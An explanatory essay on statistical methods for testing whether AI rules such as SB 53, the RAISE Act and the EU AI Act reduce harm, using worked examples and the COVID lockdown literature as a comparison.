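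Forecasts are especially poor evidence about whether a rule worked. An expert who believes that mandatory testing prevents disasters will lower their estimate of the risk as soon as a government requires testing, and the lower estimate reflects only what the expert already believed.

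## What would show that a governance measure reduced harm?

Comparing harm in countries with stricter and looser AI rules is the simplest test, but it can easily give the wrong answer because governments tend to regulate where harm is already high or expected to rise. Suppose that, without a law, voice cloning would defraud 1,000 people in one country and 100 in another. The first government passes a law that halves the number, and the second sees no need for one. A researcher then finds 500 victims in the country with the law and 100 in the country without it, and might conclude that the law makes fraud worse.

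Harm can lead governments to make rules, which economists call reverse causation. It can also lead companies to adopt safety measures. Cruise, which ran driverless cars in California, took them off the road in October 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian. A correlation can also make rules look more effective than they are. Well-organised governments may pass AI laws early and also have good fraud police, so a useless law would seem to work. Researchers can adjust for income, AI use and past harm, but no dataset records how much harm a government expected, and that expectation may be why it acted.

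Better methods are designed to estimate the counterfactual, the harm that would have occurred without the rule. All of them depend on an assumption that researchers can't fully test with the data.

### Before and after

A before-and-after comparison assumes that harm would have stayed the same without the measure. That is rarely plausible for AI, because its use is growing fast. An interrupted time series assumes instead that the earlier trend would have continued. If a country had 10, 14 and 18 incidents in the three years before a law and 20 in the year after, incidents rose by 2, but the trend pointed to 22, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 2. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) recommends an interrupted time series as a minimum when an organisation has no comparison group. The estimate will still be wrong if something else that affects incidents changed at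 the same time.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports before-and-after tests on cases from the AI Incident Database. For self-driving cars, it compares incidents in the six months before and after each of 17 events, such as fatal crashes and new federal guidance, and finds no statistically significant change. Some events were too close together for their effects to be separated. For example, Uber suspended its self-driving tests within nine days of a fatal crash in March 2018, so the crash and the suspension have the same estimated effect, a fall in incidents.

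They also tested 22 events that might have affected deepfakes, comparing the three months before each event with the three months after. Their measure of risk fell by a large and significant amount just after TikTok updated its policy in August 2020. It rose by an equally large and significant amount just after Facebook's December 2019 competition to build deepfake detectors. Crediting TikTok's policy with the fall would mean, by the same reasoning, blaming the competition for the rise.

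Neither result is convincing, because the database recorded only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month in those years. A three-month window would usually contain one incident or none. A more detailed breakdown in the same paper also shows a quiet period, labeled "COVID-era suppression", that began in July 2020, a month before TikTok's update. Abraham and colleagues describe the tests as descriptive evidence, but they also credit TikTok's policy with reducing risk, which is more than the tests can support.

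Their finding that risk did not fall after the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 is equally weak evidence against the Act, because none of its duties applied during the three months they examined.

The choice of data source can reverse the result. In the incident database, Cruise's withdrawal appears as a rise in risk because journalists wrote so much about it. In the collision reports that California requires from companies testing autonomous vehicles, Cruise had six to eight crashes a month before the withdrawal and almost none afterward.

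### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences uses a second group to estimate what would have happened without the rule:

Estimated effect = change where the rule applies − change where it does not

Suppose recorded incidents rise from 10 to 12 in a country with a new law and from 10 to 16 in a similar country without one. The estimated effect of the law is 2 − 6 = −4, so it seems to have prevented four incidents.

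The law may also have changed the share of incidents that were recorded. Suppose that share was half in both countries before the law, and the law raised it to 75% where it applied. Each country would then have had 20 actual incidents before the law. Afterwards, the country with the law would have had 16 (12 ÷ 0.75) and the other 32 (16 ÷ 0.5).

| | Country with the law | Country without it | Estimated effect |
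|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 10 to 12 | 10 to 16 | −4 |
| Recorded incidents if reporting had not changed | 10 to 8 | 10 to 16 | −8 |
| True incidents | 20 to 16 | 20 to 32 | −16 |

The estimate is half what it would have been if reporting had not changed, and a quarter of the true effect. If the law had led to every incident in its country being reported, both countries would have recorded 16 incidents and the law would have appeared to have no effect.

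Mengesha and colleagues point out that trends are less sensitive than absolute counts to biases that stay constant. But a reporting duty changes the bias just when it needs to stay constant for the study. Researchers could avoid this problem by measuring harm in a way that the law doesn't affect, for example by asking random samples of people in both countries whether anyone has used a cloned voice to defraud them.

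Even with perfect data, the method needs the parallel-trends assumption, which is that harm would have changed by the same amount in both places without the rule. This would fail if, say, people in one country were taking up chatbots much faster. An event study helps check the assumption by estimating the gap between the two groups separately for each period before and after the rule. If the gap was steady beforehand and changed afterwards, the assumption is more believable. But if companies changed their behaviour in anticipation of the rule, the earlier periods are no longer a clean baseline.

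A steady gap before a rule takes effect can't prove that the gap would have stayed steady without the rule. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, call this assumption "fundamentally untestable". They re-examined American states that raised their minimum wage between 2001 and 2007. A standard regression with separate year effects for each region found no loss of teenage jobs, while their own method found a loss. But their tests gave evidence that the groups of states had not been on similar paths before the increases, even after adjusting for differences between the states, and they advise interpreting their result with care. They had several years of data on dozens of states, which is much more than anyone has for AI laws.

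### Rules that start at different times

Countries usually adopt similar rules in different years. For a long time, researchers analyzed such cases with a two-way fixed effects regression, which removes each country's usual level of harm and each year's average and then estimates a single effect for the rule. That estimate can be badly wrong if the rule takes time to work.

Suppose two countries would each have 100 incidents a year without a law. Country A's law starts in year 2 and prevents 10 incidents in its first year and 30 in its second. Country B's law starts in year 3 and prevents 10.

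| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Country B | 100 | 100 | 90 |

Comparing A with B between years 1 and 2 gives the correct estimate of −10. Between years 2 and 3, B's incidents fall by 10 while A's fall by 20, so using A as the comparison gives +10, and B's law seems to cause harm. The regression averages the two estimates to zero, though the laws together prevented 50 incidents.

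The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that the regression is always a weighted average of simple comparisons like these. In his guide for other researchers, *So You've Been Told to Do My Difference-in-Differences Thing* (2019), he explains that the problem comes from using places that already have the rule as the comparison group. He doesn't think this makes difference-in-differences wrong in general, and he recommends event studies, which work best when a large group never gets the rule.

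Callaway and Sant'Anna solve this by estimating a separate effect for each group of countries that adopted at the same time, in each later period, and then averaging these effects. They compare each group only with countries that never adopted the rule or, if every country eventually does, with those that have not adopted it yet. In the example, this gives the correct estimate of −10 for country A in year 2 and no estimate for year 3, because by then no country is left to compare with.

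The problem seems to matter less often than the theory suggests. In *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, Hull (2026) used AI agents to re-estimate 1,430 results from 116 economics papers. Switching to a modern method reversed the sign of the estimate in 12% to 15% of comparisons. Only 3% to 4% of comparisons had both a reversed sign and a statistically significant difference between the two estimates. The modern methods were also less precise, with standard errors 9% to 40% larger on average.

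AI governance probably resembles business research more than economics. Many business studies look at decisions by firms or platforms over short periods with few adoption dates. Business findings also did worse on the same test. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, ran it on 355 results from 40 papers, and the sign of the estimated effect reversed in 18% to 25% of comparisons. The disagreements were concentrated in a few papers and in certain designs, including those where every group eventually got the treatment, as would often be the case in a study of AI companies.

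### Synthetic control

If no single country is a good comparison, researchers can combine several into a synthetic one. Suppose a country had 20, 24 and 28 incidents per million AI users in the three years before a new law. One neighbour had 10, 12 and 14, and another had 30, 36 and 42, so their average matches the country's rate in each year. If the neighbours have rates of 16 and 48 the following year, their average is 32. If the country's own rate is 27, the law's estimated effect is 5 fewer incidents per million users.

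The method assumes that a mix of neighbours that matched before the law would have kept matching without it. Three years of data is too little to be confident about that, because with enough neighbours to choose from, some mix will fit by luck. Detailed data on harm from AI rarely go back much more than three years.

To judge whether a gap of 5 is large, researchers repeat the calculation for each country without a law, as if it had passed one. With nine such countries, the strongest possible result is that the country with the law has the largest of the ten gaps, which would happen by chance one time in ten. Reaching the usual 5% level takes at least 19 comparison countries without a similar law.

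The method works even less well for companies. If the developer that a rule covers has more users than any other, no average of smaller developers can match its user count.

### Thresholds for computing power

A regression discontinuity compares cases just above a legal cut-off with cases just below it. The EU's AI Act sets such a cut-off by presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, lists the duties this places on developers, which include notifying the Commission, evaluating the model, reducing its systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. The developer of a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations has these duties and the developer of one trained with 0.9 × 10²⁵ generally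 does not, though the two models may be very similar. If models just above the cut-off did noticeably less harm than those just below it, the duties would be the likely reason.

Comparing the harm done by models just above and just below a computing threshold is a fair test of the duties that apply above it only if developers can't choose which side they end up on. But developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so a company that wants to avoid the duties can stop just short of the threshold. If the least careful companies do this, the models below the threshold will do more harm for that reason, and the duties will look effective even if they do nothing. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, argues that companies already restructure their systems to avoid regulatory thresholds, but does not measure how often this happens.

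Researchers can look for an unusual cluster of models just below a regulatory threshold for computing power. A single model below the threshold is poor evidence of avoidance, because developers also cut computing power for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new techniques for the later stages of training let companies use roughly a tenth of the computing power in the first stage with no loss of performance. Competitors also put OpenAI under time pressure.

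How much computing power to count can be disputed. If a large model generates training data for a small one, for example, it isn't obvious whether the large model's computing power should count towards the small one's total. A developer near the threshold could choose whichever accounting method puts it below. Erben and colleagues propose rules for such cases.

There are also few models to compare. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10²⁵ operations, and only some of them are close to that threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that there would be between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, which would give researchers more to compare. But Erben and colleagues recommend that the threshold capture only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It would then have to keep rising, which would suit regulators but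 leave researchers with very little data.

Even a successful study would measure the duties' effect only on models near the line, not on the most powerful models, which governments worry about most.

### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable is something that makes a rule more likely and has no other effect on harm. Suppose some parliaments happen to have a long legislative session in a given year. Of those countries, 60% pass an AI law, against 20% of the others. The countries with long sessions then average 92 incidents and the others 100. Dividing the difference in harm by the difference in adoption gives the effect of the law:

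(92 − 100) ÷ (0.6 − 0.2) = −20

Finding an instrument that affects harm only through the rule is difficult. A parliament with a long session might also pass a law on bank fraud. If that law prevented an average of two incidents per country, the estimate would include them in the AI law's effect and overstate it by 2 ÷ 0.4, or 5 incidents, where 0.4 is the strength of the link between the instrument and the rule. A weaker link would make this error larger.

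The AI Act applies to every EU member state regardless of how much harm AI has caused there. But EU membership could not serve as an instrument to isolate the Act's effect, because members also share laws on data protection, product safety and online platforms. An estimate based on an instrument also applies only to countries whose decision to regulate depended on it, so it would reveal little about the effect in a country whose government was determined to regulate anyway.

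### Counting incidents against exposure

All of these methods need a sensible way to handle counts. If incidents rise from 100 to 150 in a large country and from 10 to 15 in a small one, they have grown at the same rate, but a difference-in-differences estimate based on raw numbers would give an effect of 45 incidents. Count models avoid this by working with rates:

log(expected incidents) = baseline + effect × rule + other factors + log(exposure)

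The last term means that doubling AI use doubles the expected number of incidents, all else equal. An effect of −0.22 corresponds to an incident rate about 20% lower.

Abraham and colleagues fitted a model of this type to deepfakes. The model had no term for any particular rule, and they used its results to calculate the risk measure for their before-and-after tests. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so for exposure they used the number of stars (a kind of bookmark) users had given eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They halved the weight of each star every two years and added Google searches for "deepfake" to account for media attention.

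Whether harm appears to have fallen depends largely on how exposure is measured. Between February and September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period, but the adjusted risk was close to its historical average because the programs had gained so many stars. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky or the exposure measure had simply grown faster than the harm.

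Adjusting for exposure can also hide a rule's benefit. Cruise's crashes stopped because its cars stopped driving, so a model that adjusts for miles driven would show no benefit from the withdrawal. A ban on some use of AI is partly meant to reduce exposure, so a model of whether the ban reduced harm should either omit the adjustment for exposure or estimate the change in exposure separately.

### How many incidents a study needs

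A study has 80% power if it would detect a real effect four times out of five. For two groups with equal AI use, a rough formula gives the number of incidents needed at the usual 5% significance level:

√(incidents without the rule) − √(incidents with the rule) ≈ 2

| True reduction in harm | Incidents without the rule | Incidents with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46 | 23 |
| 20% | 350 | 280 |
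| 10% | 1,490 | 1,340 |

These are minimum figures because they assume that incidents are independent, but deepfake cases, for example, come in bursts. In Abraham and colleagues' data, the counts varied 1.85 times as much as independent events would. At that level, detecting a 20% reduction requires comparing about 650 incidents with 520.

Difference-in-differences also needs counts from before the rule, which add more random variation. It takes about 2,550 incidents in total: 670 in each group before the rule, and afterwards 670 in the group without the rule and 540 in the group with it. The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents of every kind in 2026.

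The worked example with 10, 12, 10 and 16 recorded incidents falls far short of this standard. The data would be consistent both with a law that cut the recorded rate by three-quarters and with one that more than doubled it.

Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. If the group without a rule has 10 incidents, the other group must have two or fewer for the difference to be statistically significant, so the study can only find a significant reduction if it is 80% or more. If the rule's true effect is a 20% reduction, any significant reduction the study finds will be at least four times too large. Journals and governments are more likely to notice significant results, so people are more likely to hear about the exaggerated ones.

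For a catastrophe with an annual risk of 2%, a study would need about 2,300 years of data without a rule and 2,300 years with it to detect that the rule halved the risk.

### A few companies with worldwide products

The rules that attract the most attention apply to the very few developers of the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's index covers only nine companies. Hull excluded results that depended on fewer than ten effective clusters (roughly, independent groups) because such estimates are unstable. By that standard, a study of all nine companies would be too small even with perfect data on each.

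*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) used Callaway and Sant'Anna's method to study open-source software projects that began using Cursor, an AI coding tool, at different times. There are many such projects, and they decide separately whether to adopt a tool, whereas the leading AI developers watch one another closely and often respond when one of them changes its safety policy.

The developers also sell the same models around the world. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) explains why EU rules might change products elsewhere. A company that has built a compliant version for Europe may find it cheaper to sell that version everywhere than to maintain two. This is more likely if compliance requires changes early in development, because the company would then have to maintain two sets of technology in parallel. Other governments may also copy the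 EU's law.

Spillovers between jurisdictions can hide most of a rule's effect. Suppose that without an EU rule, a model would cause 100 incidents a year in the EU and 100 in the United States. The rule leads the developer to change the model, and incidents fall to 70 in the EU and 80 in the United States. Difference-in-differences subtracts the US fall of 20 from the EU fall of 30 and gives an estimate of 10 incidents prevented, when the rule prevented 50. If the developer sold the same model in both places and incidents fell equally, the estimate would be zero.

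Spillovers can also make a rule look better than it is. Suppose a law on voice cloning prevents 10 frauds and moves another 20 abroad. Fraud then falls by 30 at home and rises by 20 elsewhere, so a study comparing the two changes would estimate that the law prevented 50 frauds, when it prevented only 10 worldwide.

Comparisons between countries should work better for products that companies adapt to local markets. Siegmann and Anderljung, writing before the AI Act was final, thought worldwide changes were less likely for credit-scoring systems and many government uses of AI. They expected worldwide changes for medical devices and some software that manages workers. A study of credit scoring in countries with and without a rule would therefore be more informative than a similar study of chatbots.

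Models also change faster than the evidence builds up. Even at the record rate of 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, it would take more than two years to collect 350 cases, and by then developers would have replaced most of the models. A rule's effect on the 2025 models may differ from its effect on the 2027 ones, and an average of the two might describe neither. Paz thinks AI rules are too new and the data too fragmented for the kind of causal studies that researchers do in education. That seems right for frontier developers, but less so for the much larger number of organisations that use AI.

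### Random and phased introduction

The most reliable way to avoid reverse causation is to choose at random who gets the rule first. Few legislatures would randomly choose which companies must obey a law, but regulators rarely have enough staff to inspect every company at once, so they could randomize the order of inspections. This is arguably fairer than other ways of choosing.

Suppose a regulator must audit 580 employers that use AI to screen job applicants but can audit only half of them this year. It chooses 290 at random to audit now and audits the rest next year. An outside body sends the same fictitious applications to all 580 employers before and after the first round, and records how many treat equally qualified applicants differently. If the audits reduce that share from 30% to 20%, a comparison of the two groups has about an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

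The outside body must test every employer in the same way. Audits will uncover problems, so counting what auditors find would make the audited employers look worse. The employers also need to be reasonably independent of one another. If many of them buy screening software from the same supplier, an audit of one could lead the supplier to fix the software for all. The regulator should therefore draw lots among suppliers and audit all the customers of those chosen, though this would leave far fewer independent units and reduce the study's statistical power.

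*Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (Athey and Imbens, 2018) proves that if the date a rule starts in each group is random, the standard difference-in-differences estimate is unbiased for a weighted average of the rule's effects. Researchers don't have to assume parallel trends in that case, because chance makes the groups comparable on average. The weights depend on when each group started, so they may not be the ones a government would choose.

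Auditing companies in random order would help even with the frontier developers, though only a little. With eight companies, there are 70 ways to choose which four are audited first. If audits had no effect, there would be only a one in 70 chance that all four audited companies improved more than the other four on the same safety tests. Audits would need a large and consistent effect to produce such a clear result, and the companies waiting their turn might improve in the meantime.

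Trials inside companies could be much larger. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials that randomly give some people access to AI and measure how it affects their performance, behaviour or wellbeing. These trials don't test rules, but a developer could use the same approach to test a safeguard that a law requires, such as directing users who mention suicide to a helpline. It would give the safeguard to a random half of its users a few weeks before the other half and compare how many in each half reached the helpline. With millions of users, it could detect even a small effect. This would show whether the safeguard works when a company uses it properly, but regulators would still need audits to find out whether companies do.

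## How can the effect of a rule be separated from changes firms would have made anyway?

Suppose a government requires AI developers to publish a safety framework, and over the next two years many more of them do. The increase could have five causes, only some of which result directly from the rule.

| Part of the rise | What happened | Did the rule cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Companies publish because the rule is in force and breaking it is costly | Yes |
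| Anticipation | Companies publish before the rule starts because they expect to have to | Yes, but before its start date |
| Aversion | Companies publish in the hope that lawmakers will drop or soften a proposed rule | The threat of a rule caused it |
| Selection | The companies being counted were already more willing to publish | No |
| Change coming anyway | Customers, insurers, staff or competitors push companies to publish | No |

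When firms improve their practices early, either to prepare for a rule or to avert it, they raise the "before" figure, so a before-and-after comparison understates the rule's effect. Improvements made to avert a law may also fade once lawmakers lose interest.

Selection can make a pledge look completely successful even if it changes no firm's behaviour. If 40 of 100 developers already publish frameworks and only those 40 sign a pledge to publish, every signatory will publish and none of the other 60 will, just as before the pledge.

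A rule can also make firms do something earlier than they would have anyway. If a developer would have published a framework in 2028 and a law makes it publish in 2026, the law's effect is that the framework is public two years earlier. A study that used only data from 2028 would find no effect.

### Legal orders and fear in the pandemic

Economists have studied this problem most thoroughly for the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020, many governments ordered people to stay at home while many people were choosing to do so anyway.

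The Blavatnik School of Government's *Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker* records how governments responded and combines nine of the measures into a stringency index:

- school closures;
- workplace closures;
- cancelled public events;
- limits on gatherings;
- public transport closures;
- stay-at-home requirements;
- public information campaigns;
- limits on movement within the country;
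- controls on international travel.

The COVID-19 Stringency Index for a given day is the plain average of its measures, each scored from 0 to 100 (Roser, 2021, *What is the COVID-19 Stringency Index?*). A government would score 11 if it ran the fullest possible information campaign and did nothing else, or if its only measure was the strictest possible stay-at-home order. If rules differ within a country, the whole country gets the score of its strictest region.

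Governments tended to impose the strictest measures when people were most afraid, so comparing the index with people's behaviour cannot show whether orders or fear kept them at home. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, tried to separate the two by comparing businesses on either side of state and county borders. They used location data from about 45 million mobile phones to count customer visits to 2.25 million American businesses. Visits fell by about 60% between the start of March and mid-April 2020.

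They grouped the businesses by commuting zone, an area where people live and work. In the Quad Cities area, for example, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island were under a stay-at-home order, while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa were not. Both sides faced much the same outbreak, so any difference between the two in the same week should be due to the order.

| What the comparison takes into account | Estimated effect of an order on visits |
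|---|---|
| Each business's usual number of visits | A fall of about half |
| The same, plus COVID deaths in the county | About a quarter smaller |
| The same, plus everything that affected the whole commuting zone that week | A fall of about 7% |

In the simplest comparison, the orders therefore account for most of the drop in visits, but in the border comparison they account for only about 7 of the 60 percentage points. Goolsbee and Syverson attribute most of the rest to fear of infection. Visits began to fall before most orders were in place, fell further where more people had died, and fell most at the busiest shops in each industry.

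Several checks support the small estimate. It was almost the same whether one side of a zone never had an order or just had it later than the other. Visits fell by 8% when governments imposed orders and rose by about 5% when they lifted them. Customers did not rush to the shops in the week before an order, and they did not travel further afterwards, as they would have if they had been crossing the border to shop.

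The orders had a small total effect but a larger effect on where people went. They moved customers from "nonessential" businesses to "essential" ones, and from restaurants and bars to food shops. Similarly, an AI law might shift AI use away from the most dangerous uses without changing the total amount.

The study measured shop visits, not infections, and it left out businesses such as factories, where visits are a poor measure of activity. In an article published by his business school, Chicago Booth, Syverson noted that the results do not imply that sweeping lockdowns are ineffective. People who stay at home to protect themselves may still give too little weight to the risk they pose to others.

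In the pandemic, shoppers had good reason to act without an order because they were protecting their own health. When an AI developer skips a safety test, most of the possible harm falls on other people, so the voluntary share of any improvement could easily be smaller.

### The dispute over lockdowns and deaths

Whether lockdowns reduced deaths is much more contested. In *A Literature Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Lockdowns on COVID-19*, the economists Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2022) pooled studies that related the stringency index to deaths, giving more weight to studies with smaller margins of error. They concluded that lockdowns in Europe and the United States had reduced COVID deaths by only 0.2%.

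*Comments on the "John Hopkins" Meta Study* (Chernozhukov, Kasahara and Schrimpf, 2022) reports that a single study received about 90% of the weight in that meta-study. The single study related the strictness of each country's rules to deaths at the same time. But an infection takes two to three weeks to appear as a reported death, so today's rules cannot affect today's deaths. The correlation had to come from governments tightening the rules as deaths rose, which made strict rules appear to increase deaths. The estimate was very precise, but it captured how governments responded to deaths rather than how the rules affected them. When Chernozhukov and colleagues used the strictness of the rules three weeks earlier, stricter rules went with slower growth in deaths.

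The economists' peer-reviewed version, Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2024), in *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?*, puts the reduction at 3.2%. The disputed study is still among the eight in the average, but it now has about 9% of the weight. Leaving it out would raise the reduction to about 4.8%. The eight estimates range from 35% fewer deaths to 12% more, and the method of averaging matters a great deal:

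| Method | Reduction in deaths | Deaths avoided in Europe by the end of June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by precision | 3.2% | 6,000 |
| Median | 5.8% | 12,000 |
| Plain average | 8.9% | 18,000 |

These figures compare lockdowns with a policy of recommendations alone, not with doing nothing. The average European lockdown scored 76 on the stringency index and the recommendations-only policy scored 44, so Herby and colleagues multiply each study's effect per point by the 32-point difference. One study found about 0.2 fewer deaths per million people for each point, so the average lockdown prevented about 6.4 more deaths per million than recommendations alone would have. This assumes that every point has the same effect, whether it came from closing schools or closing borders. Researchers who use AI governance scores to explain harm have to make the same assumption.

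Herby and colleagues argue against reverse causation by saying that governments mostly copied their neighbours. None of 37 European countries had recorded more than one COVID death per million people on the day its index passed 60. This is good evidence that governments weren't reacting to deaths at home, but they could still have been reacting to the deaths they expected after seeing Italy. A government may likewise pass an AI law because it expects harm.

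The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to an IEA report about COVID-19 lockdowns* collects criticisms of the report's 2023 version. The epidemiologist John Edmunds objected that the economists had set aside most of the evidence by accepting only one type of study. Their quality score also favoured studies by social scientists over those by epidemiologists. His colleague Nick Davies pointed out that the review found mask mandates nine times as effective as stay-at-home orders, which is hard to believe. The Science Media Centre had earlier reported the statistician Samir Bhatt's objection that the 2022 version counted any compulsory measure as a lockdown, even a rule on masks.

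The choice of studies matters because some of the excluded ones have the opposite flaw. Herby and colleagues left out a much-cited study that credited lockdowns with saving three million lives in Europe. They argue that its model implicitly assumed nobody would have kept their distance voluntarily, so every improvement had to be an effect of lockdown. A study of AI governance would make the same mistake if it assumed that companies would never improve on their own.

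A 2023 Royal Society report concluded that compulsory and other measures can greatly reduce transmission of Covid-19. Hanke, Herby and Jonung (2023) rejected that conclusion in *U.K. Covid Lockdowns*. The two sides were partly measuring different outcomes, since the Royal Society's conclusion was about transmission and the economists' was about deaths.

The criticism discredited the 0.2% figure. The later figure of 3.2% is a more defensible estimate of what compulsion added to advice, though the studies disagree too much for anyone to be confident in it. Herby and colleagues also concede that some restrictions may have been necessary to prompt voluntary caution. They cite a British survey taken on the day the prime minister announced the lockdown, in which people who answered after the announcement were more worried. An announcement can also worry people across a border, so Goolsbee and Syverson's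 comparison could miss part of the effect.

### What the AI laws added to earlier promises

AI developers made many public promises about safety before any law required them. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered testing, security and public reporting. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks the same year. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to improve how they manage severe risks. The signatories included Mistral, xAI and Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

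The laws came later and close together.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a broader safety bill |
| 10 July 2025 | The European Commission publishes its Code of Practice |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
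| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 27 March 2026 | New York's governor signs amendments to the RAISE Act |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to fine developers of general-purpose models |
| 1 January 2027 | The RAISE Act takes effect |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident. They must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any important change within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and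 state how much outsiders were involved in them.

New York's RAISE Act originally differed more from SB 53. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the governor signed it on condition that lawmakers would amend it, and that most of the amendments align it with California's law. Like SB 53, the Act requires large developers to publish risk frameworks and follow them. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two laws now have the same revenue threshold, and the Act's maximum fines are a tenth of what they were, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Some differences remain, including that a new office in New York's financial regulator can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). CIO Dive reported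 that when the governor first signed the Act, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The EU's AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

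Companies had already promised some of what these laws require.

| | Earlier promise | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Seoul, 2024 | Publish it and follow it | Code signatories write one and give it to the Commission |
| Testing for severe risks | White House, 2023 | Publish summaries of assessments | Required for models with systemic risk |
| Protecting model weights | White House, 2023 | Describe the measures | Required for models with systemic risk |
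| Incidents | Share information about risks | Report to the state within 15 days | Report to the authorities |
| Largest fine | None | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently enough. Whether a company publishes a framework is therefore a poor test of the law's effect. The parts of the law that were new for most companies are a better test: reports to the state on incidents and on risks from models used internally, protection for whistleblowers, and penalties for misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

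Lawmakers also weakened the bill, bringing it closer to what companies already did. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes made in response to opponents. Lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold above $100 million. According to the committee, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic supported the bill. If lawmakers weaken a rule to match what most companies already do, nearly all companies will comply, but the rule will have changed little.

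The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. This timing makes it hard to rule out that the firms acted in anticipation of the rules, but four of the five already had frameworks that they would probably have updated at some point.

SB 53 could even have encouraged companies to promise less. The law allows fines against a large developer that breaks its own framework, but it also lets the developer change the framework if it publishes its reasons, so a company that might not keep a strict promise has a reason to remove it. Four companies have weakened their promises to pause development, but competition is an equally plausible explanation, and nobody has shown that the law played a part.

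### Old practice counted as compliance

The White House scoring study gives signatories credit for things they may have been doing before they signed. Wang and colleagues used an automated search for anything each company had done "since the beginning of 2023" that might fit each indicator. That start date is six months before the first companies signed, in July 2023, and 18 months before Apple did.

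The effect on the scores is probably uneven. For questions about a particular model, such as how well a company protects its weights, the researchers looked at the company's main model at the end of 2024, so most of that evidence dates from after the promise. Questions about the whole company are more likely to credit practices that began before it. Meta got a yes for protecting children partly because it works with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but Facebook was already doing so more than a decade earlier.

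Counting practices that predate a promise is reasonable when measuring whether a company kept its word. A company that promises to run a bug bounty and already has one has kept its promise. But its compliance is no evidence that the promise changed anything, and readers can easily take a score of 80% to mean that the White House achieved a lot.

Some answers would probably have been the same without the commitments. All 16 companies were marked as having joined a forum on AI safety because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. More than 200 organisations joined that consortium, and most of them had never signed the commitments. Every company also reported its models' abilities, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since developers want customers to know what their products can do.

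The researchers also suspect selection, meaning that the first signatories scored higher because their business practices already fitted the commitments better. The six highest-scoring companies were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Joining the forum may have improved their practices, or careful companies may have been more likely to join.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitment changed what they did. A score taken beforehand would help more than a report written afterwards. If researchers had answered the same 30 questions in June 2023, they might have found that a company with 20 yeses at the end of 2024 had started with 17.

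### Why strict countries can have low-scoring companies

Mistral is based in France, where the EU's AI Act applies, and it came last in the 2026 AI Safety Index. The four highest-ranked companies are all American-owned, although the United States ranks only 27th in the Global Index on Responsible AI. These rankings alone do not show that strict laws have no effect on safety or make it worse.

The AI Act covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based, so Anthropic and Mistral have the same kinds of duties there. Comparing French and American developers therefore does not compare companies that are subject to the EU's rules with companies that are not.

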